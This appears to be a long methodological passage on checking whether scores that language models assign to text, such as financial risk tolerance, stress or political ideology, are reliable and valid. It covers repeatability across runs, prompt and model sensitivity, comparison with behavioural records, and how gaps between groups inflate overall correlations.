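Recent models often do well on this check. In *Automated Grading of Handwritten Assessments with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a model marked the exams of 435 students four times, and the intraclass correlation for a single run (agreement form) was 0.991. Only 49 per cent of students got the same total out of 40 on all four runs, but the correlation was still high because marks varied far more between students than between runs.

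High repeatability is weak evidence of accuracy. In *LLM Predictive Scoring and Validation* (2026), a model predicted people's ratings of an experience from what they had written about it. Across 11,020 sessions, pairs of runs correlated at 0.992, but the predictions matched people's actual ratings only 67 per cent of the time.

The most repeatable model isn't necessarily the most accurate. Zhao and Li (2026), in *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring*, had three models score 996 short science answers three times each. DeepSeek gave identical scores in 72 per cent of comparisons between runs, and GPT in 36 per cent. Yet GPT was slightly better at separating answers officially labelled correct from the rest, with an AUC of 0.909 against DeepSeek's 0.900. Qianwen was a little more repeatable than GPT but had a lower AUC, 0.872.

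Rerunning the model is a weak test when the researcher has set its "temperature", which controls randomness, to zero, because the answers should then be nearly identical. It is still worth doing, and researchers often skip it. *Conditional validity in LLM-mediated L2 assessment* (Alghamdi and Alghizzi, 2026) reviewed 52 studies of language models that score or comment on second-language learners' work. Only five of those studies had submitted the same work to the same model more than once. The differences between runs ranged from negligible to two or more scale points, and were larger with open-ended prompts and for qualities such as organisation.

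### Rewording the prompt

The wording of a prompt can change a score much more than a rerun does. *Correct Codes for the Wrong Reasons?* (Pita, 2026) collects examples from research on moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into kinds such as care and authority. GPT-4 found only about 15 per cent of the comments that human coders had marked as about authority when researchers asked it a separate yes-or-no question about each kind. When other researchers listed all the kinds and asked which applied, it marked far too many, and human coders agreed with only 13 to 19 per cent of its labels.

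Those two results come from different studies, so the prompt may not explain the whole difference. A third study tested different prompts on the same comments. The model found authority 96 per cent more often than the human coders when the prompt had no worked examples, and 38 per cent less often when it did. The same changes hardly affected the results for care, which suggests that some constructs are much more sensitive to the prompt's wording than others.

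Less obvious choices, such as the rating scale, can also matter. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100, and found that models agreed best with people on the 0 to 5 scale. A researcher studying the forums could write five versions of the risk prompt in advance, score a sample of posts with each, and calculate the intraclass correlation across versions. Picking the version that gives the largest gap between the forums would not test whether the score is repeatable.

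### Changing the model

The most thorough test of changing only the model comes from finance. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (Boustanifar and Mansouri, 2026) used 1,946 earnings calls from 2024, in which managers of companies in the S&P 500 index of large American firms discussed results with analysts. Seven models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek and Alibaba, scored the managers' answers in the question-and-answer part on thirteen measures. Every model received the same definitions, scales and instructions, and ran at temperature zero.

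The average rank correlation between two models was 0.52. The models agreed well on sentiment and poorly on integrity. The table gives four of the thirteen measures and the averages for all thirteen.

| Measure | Mean rank correlation between models | Variation common to all models | Reliability of seven-model average: ranking | Reliability of seven-model average: level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.85 | 74% | 0.97 | 0.95 |
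| Uncertainty | 0.64 | 21% | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| Integrity | 0.32 | 13% | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Specificity ratio | 0.23 | 4% | 0.49 | 0.22 |
| Average of all 13 | 0.52 | 34% | 0.84 | 0.72 |

The "variation common to all models" is the agreement form of the intraclass correlation for a single model. On average, 34 per cent of the variation in scores came from differences between calls that were shared across models. Another 33 per cent came from some models giving higher scores overall than others, and the remaining 32 per cent from particular models responding differently to particular calls.

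Some disagreements arose because the models differed in what they counted as political risk. On one call, managers at the retailer Best Buy discussed import tariffs. OpenAI's model gave the call a political risk score of 0.75 and cited the tariffs, while Alibaba's Qwen mentioned the same discussion but gave a score of 0.

The specificity ratio had the lowest agreement of all the measures, even though its precise definition makes it look like the easiest to agree on. It is the number of specific items, such as names, dates and sums of money, divided by the number of words. The models' median counts of specific items ranged from 12 to 100, and their estimates of the number of words ranged from a tenth of the true figure to more than double it. Substituting the true word count raised the average correlation from 0.23 to 0.47. Researchers who need a word count should use ordinary software.

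Disagreement between models might be useful if it showed which calls were ambiguous. Boustanifar and Mansouri found that it didn't predict the spread of analysts' later forecasts, the size of their errors, or three signs of disagreement among investors (bid-ask spreads, trading volume and the variance of returns). This suggests that much of the disagreement comes from the models rather than the calls, but the test averaged disagreement over all thirteen measures, which could hide a relation for one of them. The models' stated confidence didn't help either, since pairs of models agreed slightly less when both were confident.

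The choice of model also affected the conclusions of later analysis. Boustanifar and Mansouri ran the same regression of share-price returns around the call on each model's scores. For climate risk, the estimated effect of a one-standard-deviation increase in the score ranged from −0.4 to +0.2 percentage points, and only Qwen's estimate, the most negative, was statistically significant. For sentiment, the estimates were positive and significant with all seven models, but ranged from 0.9 to 1.4 percentage points. No measure had significant estimates with opposite signs, so the usual danger is finding a significant effect with one model but not with another.

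### What averaging over models repairs

Averaging the scores of several models reduces the disagreements that are specific to one model and one text. With $k$ models, the reliability of the average is

$$G=\frac{\sigma_t^2}{\sigma_t^2+\sigma_e^2/k}\quad\text{for rankings},\qquad \Phi=\frac{\sigma_t^2}{\sigma_t^2+\sigma_r^2/k+\sigma_e^2/k}\quad\text{for levels},$$

where $\sigma_r^2$ is now the variance between the models' average levels. For uncertainty, the three shares of the variance are 21, 62 and 17 per cent. With seven models, $G$ is about 0.90, because most of the disagreement was about level and doesn't affect the ranking. $\Phi$ is only 0.65, so a different set of seven models could give noticeably higher or lower scores overall.

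Rankings reached a reliability of 0.80 for ten of the thirteen measures, but score levels did so for only five. Averaging would therefore be more useful to a researcher ranking day traders by risk tolerance than to a broker applying a fixed cut-off.

Averaging cannot remove an error that all the models share. If all seven give higher risk scores to posts full of trading slang, the formulas count the effect of the slang as common variation, which makes the average look more reliable. The models agreed with each other on sentiment, but their average score correlated only 0.29 with an established measure that counts positive and negative words. Boustanifar and Mansouri point out that word counts aren't a ground truth for sentiment either, so the low correlation doesn't show which measure is wrong.

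They had chosen inexpensive models in November 2025, and newer ones agree more. When they switched to the September 2026 versions on 250 of the calls, the correlation between OpenAI's and Google's models rose from 0.37 to 0.61 for the specificity ratio and from 0.68 to 0.73 for management clarity. Better models will probably reduce the disagreement further, but for now checking scores with a second model is cheap, so researchers have little excuse for not doing it.

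### Agreement with human coders

Human coders disagree with one another. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026), three people rated how well models had interpreted what someone said, and the intraclass correlation for a single rater was only 0.49 to 0.55. A model that agrees poorly with one such rater may still agree as well as a second person would, so it is better to compare the model with the average of several raters.

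Pita argues that agreement with coders shows reliability but does not establish validity, because a model can reach the right code through a correlate of the construct. In one example, a study by Sandra Matz and colleagues, ChatGPT and human raters judged romantic attraction from speed-date transcripts. Their judgments correlated at 0.21 to 0.35 with each other, but only at about 0.12 with whether the couple exchanged contact details. Both treated negative words such as "no" and "not" as signs of rejection, although in these conversations those words weakly predicted attraction.

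Errors may also differ between groups. Pita cites another study, of interviews with Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi hosts, in which models' errors on ten of nineteen codes varied with the characteristics of the people interviewed. Such errors could create a group difference that isn't in the interviews, so a researcher should measure agreement separately among the day traders and the pension savers.

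Research on language tests suggests the same. Alghamdi and Alghizzi report several studies in which models gave scores similar to expert raters' but emphasised different features of the text. They do not say how many. Of the 52 studies, 42 compared model scores with human scores, but only 11 looked directly at whether the scores represented the intended ability. Their estimate of the average correlation with human scores, 0.66, is based on just three studies. They withdrew an earlier estimate of 0.74, based on 21 studies, because they could not reconstruct the data behind it.

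Pita seems to separate reliability from validity too sharply. If coders follow a careful definition and the sample includes difficult cases, such as cautious posts full of trading slang, the model's agreement with the coders is some evidence that it responds to the construct. This evidence is weak when most cases are easy, because a model that responds only to a correlate would score those correctly too.

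### Scoring each part of the construct separately

Pita's remedy, "grain calibration", replaces one broad question with several narrow ones. The researcher uses theory to divide the construct into components and turns each into yes-or-no questions. The model answers each question separately and quotes the words that justify its answer. An explicit rule then combines the answers, and the researcher revises the questions where the results conflict with the theory.

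For risk tolerance, the questions might be whether the author describes a choice that could lose money, whether the money is the author's own, and whether the author accepts a larger possible loss to pursue a larger gain. The rule might require a yes to all three. A post that only explains how options work would then fail, even if it used a lot of trading vocabulary.

Pita (2026), in *Trusting sovereign language models as scientific instruments*, tested the method on 748 Reddit comments about authority, adapted into European Portuguese. The test compares how well a model agrees with human coders, measured by F1, when it gets a single broad prompt and when it gets the separate questions. Pita calls the difference between the two scores the "recovery gap". For AMALIA, a small model built with Portuguese public funds, F1 was 0.71 with the single prompt and 0.36 with the questions. For the much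 larger GPT-OSS-120B, the scores were 0.75 and 0.73.

Pita concludes that AMALIA's agreement with the coders depends heavily on shortcuts. The gap alone does not prove this, because the separate questions may have been too hard for AMALIA, however it handled the single prompt. It marked an authority or social order as present in only 18 per cent of the comments, although the coders had marked about half of them as expressing the construct. Better evidence comes from 46 comments that AMALIA marked as authority when the coders had unanimously said no. Another language model attributed 36 of these errors to shortcuts such as general moral outrage or the mere mention of a powerful person. However, two differently prompted copies of that model agreed on only 63 per cent of the comments, and a third pass settled the rest.

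A small gap does not prove validity either, as Pita accepts. GPT-OSS might answer the narrow questions properly and still use a shortcut on the broad one. The narrow questions can also have shortcuts of their own, and a quotation shows only that the words are in the text, not that they determined the answer. AMALIA's quotations were themselves unreliable. In more than half of the comments it got wrong, its evidence was at best partly grounded in the text.

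The method's main benefit is therefore that it makes errors visible. If a post about someone else's losses gets a high risk score, the researcher can see which question was answered wrongly, check the quotation and rewrite the question. If the researcher uses the combined answers as the score, the explicit rule also provides some evidence of validity, because it ties the score to a definition others can inspect and dispute. But this evidence concerns only what the post's author wrote. Pita says the recovery gap does not establish criterion validity, and a day trader whose posts pass all three questions may still keep most of the account in cash.

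## Choosing a record of behaviour to compare the score with

Account records can show whether a trader takes the risks their posts suggest, but only if the records are a fair test of the score. A good record of behaviour comes from a source other than the scored text and covers the same people and period. It is reliable, and it captures behaviour that the theory of the construct predicts. The model that produced the score has not scored or summarised the record, and the researcher has not used it to define the groups.

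### Testing the account records

The researcher gets the records from the authors' brokers because trades mentioned in the posts would not be independent evidence, since the model reads those mentions too. Even brokers' records can overlap with the posts. If an author writes "I'm 80 per cent in options", the score may match the account simply because the author described it. That match would tell the researcher little about whether the model can recognise risk tolerance in other posts, so the researcher should remove such statements before scoring.

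Ordinary software can calculate the share of an account in volatile assets, but it needs a list of which assets are volatile. If the language model generates that list, its assumptions about risk affect both the score and the record of behaviour. A fixed rule based on how much each asset's price moved over the past year avoids this.

The researcher defined the groups by forum membership, without using the account records. If the researcher had instead defined a day trader as anyone with more than half their account in volatile assets, the groups' accounts would differ by definition. A score that only picked up trading slang would then probably correlate with the accounts across the whole sample. The cut-off would also leave less variation within each group for the score to track.

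The theory predicts that more risk-tolerant people will hold more volatile assets. It makes no clear prediction about how often they log in, since a nervous investor may check an account more often than a bold one. The prediction about holdings has exceptions. A cautious person with a large pension elsewhere may keep a small account for gambling, and an employee may hold company shares that came with the job. Asking authors how much of their savings the account represents would help, as would writing down the prediction before looking at the data.

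The researcher can check reliability by comparing each author's holdings in odd and even weeks. Day traders often sell everything before the market closes, so end-of-day balances could show a reckless trader holding only cash. Those balances could pass the reliability check and still be misleading, so the researcher should average holdings over trading hours.

A 1934 study may have compared one person's behaviour with another person's answers. The sociologist Richard LaPiere travelled across the United States with a young Chinese couple, and almost every hotel and restaurant served them politely. He then wrote to ask whether each establishment would accept Chinese guests, and almost all the replies were no. *The Influence of Attitudes on Behavior* (Ajzen, Fishbein and colleagues, 2021) reports a later objection that the person who answered the letter may not have been the person who served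 the couple. Similarly, in the forums, one spouse may write the posts while the other manages a joint account. Posts from 2023 may also be poor evidence about an account in 2026, and authors who agree to share their records may differ from those who refuse.

### Why questionnaires and expert ratings are not enough

A risk tolerance questionnaire would be much easier to obtain than account records. The questionnaire and ratings from financial advisers who read the posts would both provide convergent evidence, but neither is a record of behaviour. An author who likes to sound bold can do so in a questionnaire as easily as in a post, and the advisers would be rating the same posts that the model scored.

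A study of daily stress shows both the value and the limits of such evidence. *Evaluating Large Language Model–Derived Outputs as Psychological Measures* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2026) followed 279 Korean call-centre workers for 15 days. The workers recorded short spoken accounts of their mood and stress three times a day and rated their stress from 0 to 10 twice a day. GPT-5.2 scored each day's transcript on 13 features, such as negative emotion and time pressure. Background information, such as age, personality and symptoms of depression, explained 13.2 per cent of the variation in daily stress ratings. Adding features from a standard word-counting program raised this to 16.9 per cent, and adding GPT-5.2's features instead raised it to 30.4 per cent.

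This is a clear improvement over counting words. But the workers gave each rating after describing their stress aloud, so the rating and the transcript are two accounts of the same hours by the same person.

Jeong and colleagues doubt that questionnaires are a good standard. They also tried to predict which workers would score above a cut-off on the Perceived Stress Scale, a ten-item questionnaire with no agreed threshold for high stress. A psychiatrist and two clinical psychologists reviewed the 42 workers for whom the prediction was wrong. When the model predicted high stress but the worker's score did not exceed the cut-off, 53 per cent of the reasons the experts gave concerned limitations of the questionnaire. When the model missed high stress, half of the reasons concerned limitations of the model.

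The experts may be right, but they read the same transcripts as the model and saw summaries of its scores. Their initials also suggest that all three co-wrote the paper. And if a researcher can blame the questionnaire whenever it disagrees with the score, no result will count against the score. Sick leave records could help settle such disagreements, because they come from neither the transcript nor an expert's reading of it. Jeong and colleagues name absenteeism and use of health care among the outcomes that would give more direct support to clinical claims.

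### Comparing the main channels

The ratings below are rough, and a particular study may do better or worse.

| Channel | Cost | Reliability | Privacy | Distance from the construct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes | Low for legislators; ballots are usually secret | High over many votes | Public for legislators | Fairly close for ideology, but parties also influence votes |
| Donations | Low where the law requires disclosure | Low for people who rarely give | Often public, with names | Fairly close for political support, but wealth matters |
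| Purchases and account records | High, because access needs consent | Good over several months | Sensitive | Close for financial risk, but income matters |
| Clinic visits and sick leave | High | Low over short periods, because they are rare | Very sensitive | Moderate; access to care and sick pay matter |
| Phone and wearable data | Moderate to high | Good for some habits, but with many gaps | Very sensitive, especially location | Far; one pattern can have many causes |
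| Choices in experiments | Moderate | Often low | Fairly easy to protect | Close in theory, but artificial |
| Platform logs | Low for the platform, high for outsiders | Good for frequent actions | Sensitive if linked to names | Varies; the platform's design affects behaviour |

Two equally anxious people may have very different records of clinic visits, because seeing a doctor takes time, an available appointment and sometimes money. Ajzen and colleagues describe a meta-analysis of 466 results in which attitudes predicted behaviour less well when the behaviour was difficult or subject to strong social pressure. Sick leave has the added problem that employers hold the records. Jeong and colleagues warn that workers may not feel free to refuse to take part when an employer sponsors a study, and say that employers should not see individual results.

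Phones and wearables record behaviour continuously, but its meaning is often unclear. Someone who stays at home for a week may be depressed, physically ill or working on a deadline. *OAK-Mind* (Ji, Jiang et al., 2026) reviews mixed evidence on such data. One study linked time at home to later symptoms of depression, while another found mostly small and non-significant links between a person's phone use and later depression, anxiety or isolation. Location data also predicted depression much less well in a large, varied sample than in a smaller sample of students.

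Missing data are a further problem. In *Evidence-Grounded Mapping of Multimodal Human Sensing to Psychological Transdiagnostic Dimensions*, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2026) retained only 21 per cent of 69,602 days of phone and wearable records after matching them with self-reports. They wanted to relate the data to a 45-item psychiatric questionnaire, but found a closely matching measure for only 8 items, even counting the participants' answers to other questionnaires.

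Platform logs can cover millions of actions. For an AI system, the closest equivalent is a log of its tool calls, which are the commands it sends to other software. A log of how often people post would be a poor choice for the forums, because the model already reads those posts.

### Matching the score to the behaviour

A general attitude is a poor guide to a specific act. Ajzen and Fishbein (1977), in *Attitude-Behavior Relations*, describe attitudes and behaviour by their target, action, context and time. Their review found strong relations between attitudes and behaviour only when at least the target and the action matched closely.

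In one study from around 1970, general attitudes to the church had a median correlation of .19 with specific acts such as attending services and giving money. In another from about the same time, attitudes to using birth control had a median correlation of .68 with using it. Ajzen and colleagues think the closer match between attitude and behaviour in the second study probably explains the difference, though the studies also differed in topic.

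For the forum accounts, the target is the author's own savings, the action is holding volatile assets, the context is a personal brokerage account, and the time is the months in which the author wrote the posts. A prompt about willingness to take financial risks matches these reasonably well. A prompt about willingness to take risks in general might also give high scores to authors who write about motorcycling, even though there is no strong reason to expect them to buy options.

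Research on risk supports choosing a record of behaviour on the same subject as the score. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, examined 65,432 correlations between measures of risk preference. They considered several possible reasons why some correlations were higher than others, and the most important was whether both measures concerned the same domain, such as investing or smoking.

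The question put to the model can also be too close to the record. A researcher could ask the model to guess what share of each author's account is in volatile assets, which is exactly what the record shows. A high correlation would then show only that the model can guess people's holdings. To claim that the score measures risk tolerance, the researcher would need other evidence, such as a relation between the score and how much insurance the authors buy.

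### Adding up many acts

People can express the same attitude in different ways. Ajzen and colleagues give the example of two people who like the church equally, but one gives money and the other gives time. Measuring only one of these acts would make one of them look indifferent. The personality psychologist Seymour Epstein argued that researchers should combine behaviour across many occasions and situations, so that the peculiarities of each one tend to cancel out.

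In one study, students reported their attitudes towards a proposed graduation exam, and could then sign a petition against it, volunteer to help the campaign and pledge hours of work. Their attitudes correlated .34 to .43 with the separate acts, but .60 with a scale that combined all three.

A simple formula shows why this happens. If a score correlates $r$ with each of $k$ acts, and every pair of acts correlates $\rho$, the score's correlation with the sum of the standardised acts is

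$$r_k = r\sqrt{\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}}.$$

Suppose a risk score correlates 0.15 with an author's risky trading in any one week, and any two weeks of trading correlate 0.10. The score will correlate 0.34 with the total for 10 weeks and 0.44 with the total for 50, but adding more weeks cannot raise the correlation above 0.47. Adding weeks helps less when trading is more strongly correlated from week to week. If that correlation were 0.50, the 10-week figure would be only 0.20.

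Adding up acts, like averaging over models, cannot remove an influence that all of them share, such as an author's wealth. Epstein also warned that combining the wrong things can lose information and make a measure less reliable and less valid. A total of an author's options trades, cigarettes and speeding fines would probably be a worse test of a financial risk score than the trades alone.

### How well self-reports track behaviour in people

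A correlation of 0.2 between an LLM score and behaviour is often as high as the correlation between people's own answers and their behaviour. In 1937 Corey measured students' attitudes to cheating and then let them mark their own tests. Ajzen and colleagues recount that the attitudes had almost no correlation with how much the students cheated. In 1969 Allan Wicker reviewed studies of attitudes and behaviour and found correlations that were rarely above 0.30 and often close to zero.

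Questionnaire scores also correlate weakly with behaviour in laboratory tasks. Dang, King and Inzlicht (2020), in *Why Are Self-Report and Behavioral Measures Weakly Correlated?*, report average correlations of 0 to 0.20 between questionnaires and tasks meant to measure the same thing, whether self-control, emotional intelligence, empathy, risk preference or creativity.

Dang and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that many tasks are unreliable measures of individuals. In the Stroop task, people name the colour of the letters in a word, and nearly everyone is slower when the word "green" appears in red. Experimenters like such a consistent effect, but it leaves only small differences between people, which random error can easily hide.

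The other explanation is that a task usually measures the best someone can do under controlled conditions, while a questionnaire asks what they typically do. For example, people with traits such as narcissism and psychopathy seem able to empathise but less inclined to. They describe themselves as less empathetic, but these traits are unrelated to performance on reliable empathy tasks.

Later evidence on risk suggests that unreliability is not the main problem. Bagaïni and colleagues estimated an average reliability of 0.61 for questions about people's attitudes to risk and 0.25 for tasks such as choosing between lotteries. With these reliabilities, the two would correlate at about 0.39 ($\sqrt{0.61\times0.25}$) if they reflected exactly the same trait. The observed correlations between different kinds of measure were around 0.1 or lower. Attitudes to risk correlated about as weakly with how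 often people reported risky behaviour such as drinking or smoking. Differences in reliability explained less than 1 per cent of the variation among the correlations.

Studies of self-control are harder to interpret. *Revisiting the relationship between impulsivity, apathy, and action control* (2026) found that questionnaire answers were largely unrelated to performance on a stop-signal task, in which people must hold back a response they are about to make. But *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize correlations* shows that such tasks can establish little. It reanalysed data from a Stroop task and a task in which people judge an arrow while ignoring the arrows beside it. The 95 per cent interval for the correlation between them ran from −0.27 to 0.39, so even two tasks meant to measure the same ability might be moderately related or unrelated.

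A single laboratory task is a poor test of an LLM score, even though it records behaviour. In *Simple questionnaires outperform behavioral tasks to measure socio-emotional skills in students*, a study of French students in low-income schools, a task predicted outcomes less well than questionnaires did. The questionnaire that teachers filled in predicted them best, although researchers had expected it to be the worst method.

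Tasks can be more useful for following changes in one person than for comparing people. Dang and colleagues cite a study in which changes in a person's performance on an impulse-control task predicted whether they would snack in the next hour, but differences in performance between people did not predict who snacked more. A researcher tracking daily stress should therefore look for a daily record, while one ranking day traders needs a record that distinguishes between people.

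Records from everyday life may be a better test than laboratory tasks, but Bagaïni and colleagues note that few studies test risk measures against real outcomes. They suggest stock portfolios as one such outcome. The forum researcher could also get a more relevant baseline by giving the authors a risk questionnaire and comparing their answers with the same account records. If the questionnaire correlated 0.25 with the accounts and the LLM score 0.20, the score would be almost as informative as asking people directly.

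The baseline may differ between the forums. In one experiment that Ajzen and colleagues describe, people rated their interest in several kinds of puzzle and then chose which to work on. The ratings correlated .51 and .54 with two measures of their choices if they had already tried the puzzles, but only .22 and .20 if they had only been shown descriptions and examples already solved. Day traders probably have more experience of large gains and losses than pension savers. Their posts might therefore match their account records more closely, even if the model scores both forums equally well.

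### When the behaviour is in the training data

A questionnaire score depends only on the answers someone gives, but a language model's score can also depend on facts from the model's training data. If a model scores a senator's speech for ideology, the speech may contain enough clues to identify the senator, whose roll-call votes are public. The score could then match the votes whatever views the senator expresses in the speech. It would look like an excellent measure of ideology but might fail completely on speeches by an unknown candidate.

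As with group cues, the simplest check is to score the names or usernames alone. If these scores also correlate with the behaviour, the model may have information from outside the text. Masking names helps, but a capable model may still recognise a well-known author from a phrase or an event. Comparing the correlation for famous and obscure authors can show whether it depends on recognition, although the two groups may also write differently.

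Private records are less likely than public ones to be in a model's training data. Jeong and colleagues argue that GPT-5.2 could not have been trained on the workers' recordings and ratings, because they kept both in protected storage and never published them. The brokers' records are private too, but some day traders post screenshots of their accounts, and those could be in a training set.

Researchers can also use behaviour from after the model's training data ends, so that the model wasn't trained on those particular acts. But a senator's votes next year will probably resemble last year's, so a model trained on the old votes can still produce a score that predicts the new ones.

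### When a model has interpreted the behaviour

A behavioural record stops being independent if a model interprets it before the comparison. Translating text can cause a similar problem. The word-counting program that Jeong and colleagues used has no Korean dictionary, so GPT-5.2 first translated the transcripts into English, which meant the same model influenced both sets of scores. When they repeated the analysis with another model's translation, 13 of 54 results changed by more than a limit they had set in advance, and all 13 involved the word counts.

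Phone and wearable data may contain thousands of numbers for each person, which makes it more tempting to have an LLM summarise them. It might produce a summary such as "slept badly, stayed at home and seems withdrawn". The first two statements describe behaviour, but "withdrawn" is a psychological judgement. A researcher who compares that judgement with an LLM-derived score from the person's diary is comparing two LLM-derived measures.

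Hu and colleagues tested how such summaries affect the information in the data. Seven models rated 29 psychiatric symptoms from phone and wearable records covering 14,592 days, once directly and once after summarising the records in psychological terms. GPT 5.4 then judged whether each rating fitted the original records. Excluding the lowest ratings where there was no relevant evidence, 80.6 per cent of the direct ratings fitted, compared with 21.8 per cent of those based on summaries. The fall ranged from 4 percentage points for Mistral Large 3 to 82 for Grok 4.3.

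These percentages are hard to trust as measures of accuracy. The participants had never answered the symptom questions, so there were no correct answers to compare with the ratings. It is also odd that only 7.6 per cent of direct ratings fitted when the models used self-reports, which contain much more information about symptoms than step counts do. Summarising the self-reports first raised the figure to 53.4 per cent. Still, the fall with phone and wearable data occurred in all seven models, and a short summary could easily leave out small changes in behaviour or gaps in the record.

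Lost detail would usually weaken a real correlation, but shared assumptions can create a false one. In OAK-Mind, a system built by Ji and colleagues, separate language-model agents interpret sleep, activity, location and phone use. Each agent's prompt includes research findings on how that behaviour relates to depression or anxiety. The system also receives the person's earlier questionnaire answers and predicts whether their symptoms have improved or worsened. The prediction may be useful to a clinician, but it is not an independent record of behaviour. If both OAK-Mind and the model that scores a diary treat staying at home as a sign of depression, they will agree about someone who stays at home and writes about it, whether or not that person is depressed.

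A model trained on sensor data can still end up predicting self-reports. In *LENS*, Xu, Pillai and colleagues (2025) trained a model to describe symptoms from phone and wearable data, using 50,957 sets of ratings from 258 people with depression. The descriptions the model learned from were rewritten versions of the participants' own ratings, so it predicts what people would say about themselves.

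It is safer to define the behavioural measure as a number before any model sees the data. Hours asleep, distance travelled and the share of an account in volatile assets all leave out a great deal, but a fixed formula can calculate them without any judgement about what they imply about the person.

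## Calculating whether the score tracks behaviour inside each group

If the researcher combines the forums and calculates one correlation between authors' risk scores and the volatility of their accounts, that correlation could be 0.50 even if the score gives no information about which day traders, or which pension savers, hold more volatile accounts.

### How a gap between groups produces a correlation

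On a graph of the volatility of account holdings against risk scores, each forum forms a cloud of points. The day traders' cloud is higher and further to the right because they have both more volatile accounts and higher scores. A line fitted through all the points will slope upwards even if each cloud is round, meaning that scores and volatility are uncorrelated within each forum.

For two groups of equal size, the overall correlation is

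$$r=\eta_x\eta_y+\sqrt{(1-\eta_x^2)(1-\eta_y^2)}\;r_w,\qquad \eta^2=\frac{d^2}{d^2+4}.$$

Here $r$ is the correlation across everyone, and $r_w$ is the within-group correlation, assumed equal in both groups. The subscript $x$ stands for the score and $y$ for the behaviour. For each, $d$ is the difference between the two group averages divided by the within-group standard deviation, and $\eta^2$ is the share of the total variance that comes from that difference. If the group with the higher average score has the lower average behaviour, the term $\eta_x\eta_y$ is negative.

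If the standard deviation within each group is 1, each group's average lies $d/2$ from the overall average. The gap between the groups therefore adds $d^2/4$ to the within-group variance of 1, so its share of the total variance is $\eta^2 = (d^2/4)/(1+d^2/4) = d^2/(d^2+4)$. The covariance splits the same way, into $d_xd_y/4$ from the gap and $r_w$ from within the groups.

Suppose the forums are 2 standard deviations apart on both the score and the account share. Then $\eta^2$ is 4/8, or 0.5, for both. If $r_w$ is zero, the overall correlation is 0.50. With normally distributed scores, the AUC for telling the forums apart is 0.92, and a cut-off halfway between the two averages puts 84 per cent of authors in the right forum. These three figures all come from the same gap between the forums, though a paper could present them as separate pieces of evidence. Within each forum, the score does not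 track differences in account share.

If $r_w$ is 0.3, the overall correlation rises to 0.65, while the AUC and the accuracy stay the same. If $r_w$ is −0.3, so that the score tends to rank authors in the wrong order within each forum, the overall correlation is still 0.35. The overall correlation depends less on $r_w$ the further apart the groups are.

| Gap on both measures ($d$) | Overall $r$ if $r_w=0$ | Overall $r$ if $r_w=0.3$ | Overall $r$ if $r_w=0.7$ |
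|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| 6 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.97 |

The correlation also depends on the mix of authors. If a proportion $p$ of the sample are day traders, the gap adds a variance of $p(1-p)d^2$, rather than the $d^2/4$ for equal groups. With 10 per cent day traders and a gap of 2 on both measures, the gap alone would produce a correlation of 0.26. The researcher could raise this to 0.50 just by recruiting equal numbers from each forum.

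A reader can also solve the formula for $r_w$. If a paper reports an overall correlation of 0.55 and gaps of 2 on both measures, then $r_w$ is $(0.55-0.50)/0.50$, or only 0.10.

Calculating the correlation separately in each forum is better than subtracting each forum's averages and correlating everyone together. The second method gives a single pooled figure, and a pooled figure of 0.2 could mean 0.4 among the day traders and zero among the pension savers. The researcher should also plot the points, because many pension savers may hold almost no volatile assets, in which case one or two unusual accounts could determine the correlation. A rank correlation, which uses only the order of the values, is less sensitive to such accounts.

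### Scores that separate US senators by party

This problem arises in real research on politicians' ideology, with parties in place of forums. The behaviour is roll-call voting, which political scientists usually summarise with DW-NOMINATE, a method that places members of Congress on a liberal-conservative scale based on their voting patterns.

Wu, Nagler and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Used to Estimate the Latent Positions*, had ChatGPT choose the more conservative senator in each of the 5,151 possible pairs from the 116th Congress. They converted its choices into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, in which a senator's score depends on how often ChatGPT chose that senator and over whom. The scores correlated with DW-NOMINATE at 0.967 across all senators, 0.838 among Democrats and 0.649 among Republicans.

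The within-party figures are high, but they provide little evidence of how well ChatGPT scores text, because it received only each senator's name, party and state. The prompt supplied the group label, and anything else the model used came from its training data, which probably included reports of the votes. The scores were also highly repeatable, with correlations of at least 0.997 between complete runs, but they left more than half of the variation in Republican senators' votes unexplained.

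Mitch McConnell was the 38th most conservative senator by votes but the 2nd by ChatGPT's scores, and nine of the ten senators whose ranks differed most were Republicans. Wu and colleagues suggest that the senators' public positions on Donald Trump, his policies and his nominees explain these differences. They also compared the scores with a survey in which 1,110 political activists judged pairs of senators, and with a scale based on campaign donations. Among Republicans, the scores' partial correlation was 0.68 with the activists' judgements (holding votes and donations constant), 0.47 with votes and −0.36 with the donation scale. The scores seem to capture reputation at least as much as voting, which is a problem only if the researcher wants to measure how senators vote.

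Le Mens and Gallego (2023), in *Scaling Political Texts with ChatGPT*, scored what senators had written, which is closer to the forum example. They sampled 100 tweets from each of 97 senators in the 117th Congress and had GPT-4 rate each tweet from 0 (extremely left) to 100 (extremely right). The average ratings correlated 0.97 with roll-call votes. They then gave the model all of a senator's tweets in one prompt, and the table compares those results with the results from senators' names.

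| What the model judged | Compared with | All senators | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | Roll-call votes | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.65 |
| Tweets | Roll-call votes | 0.96 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Tweets | Campaign donations | 0.96 | 0.25 | 0.53 |

Among Democrats, the tweet scores track votes fairly well but donations poorly. The overall correlations, 0.96 with both votes and donations, don't show this difference because the parties are so far apart on all three measures.

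With only about 50 senators in each party, small differences in the table mean little. Treating the senators as a sample gives a 95 per cent interval of about 0.47 to 0.79 around the Republican figure of 0.66. GPT-4 may also have recognised some of the senators, although the researchers gave it only the text of the tweets, with links hidden.

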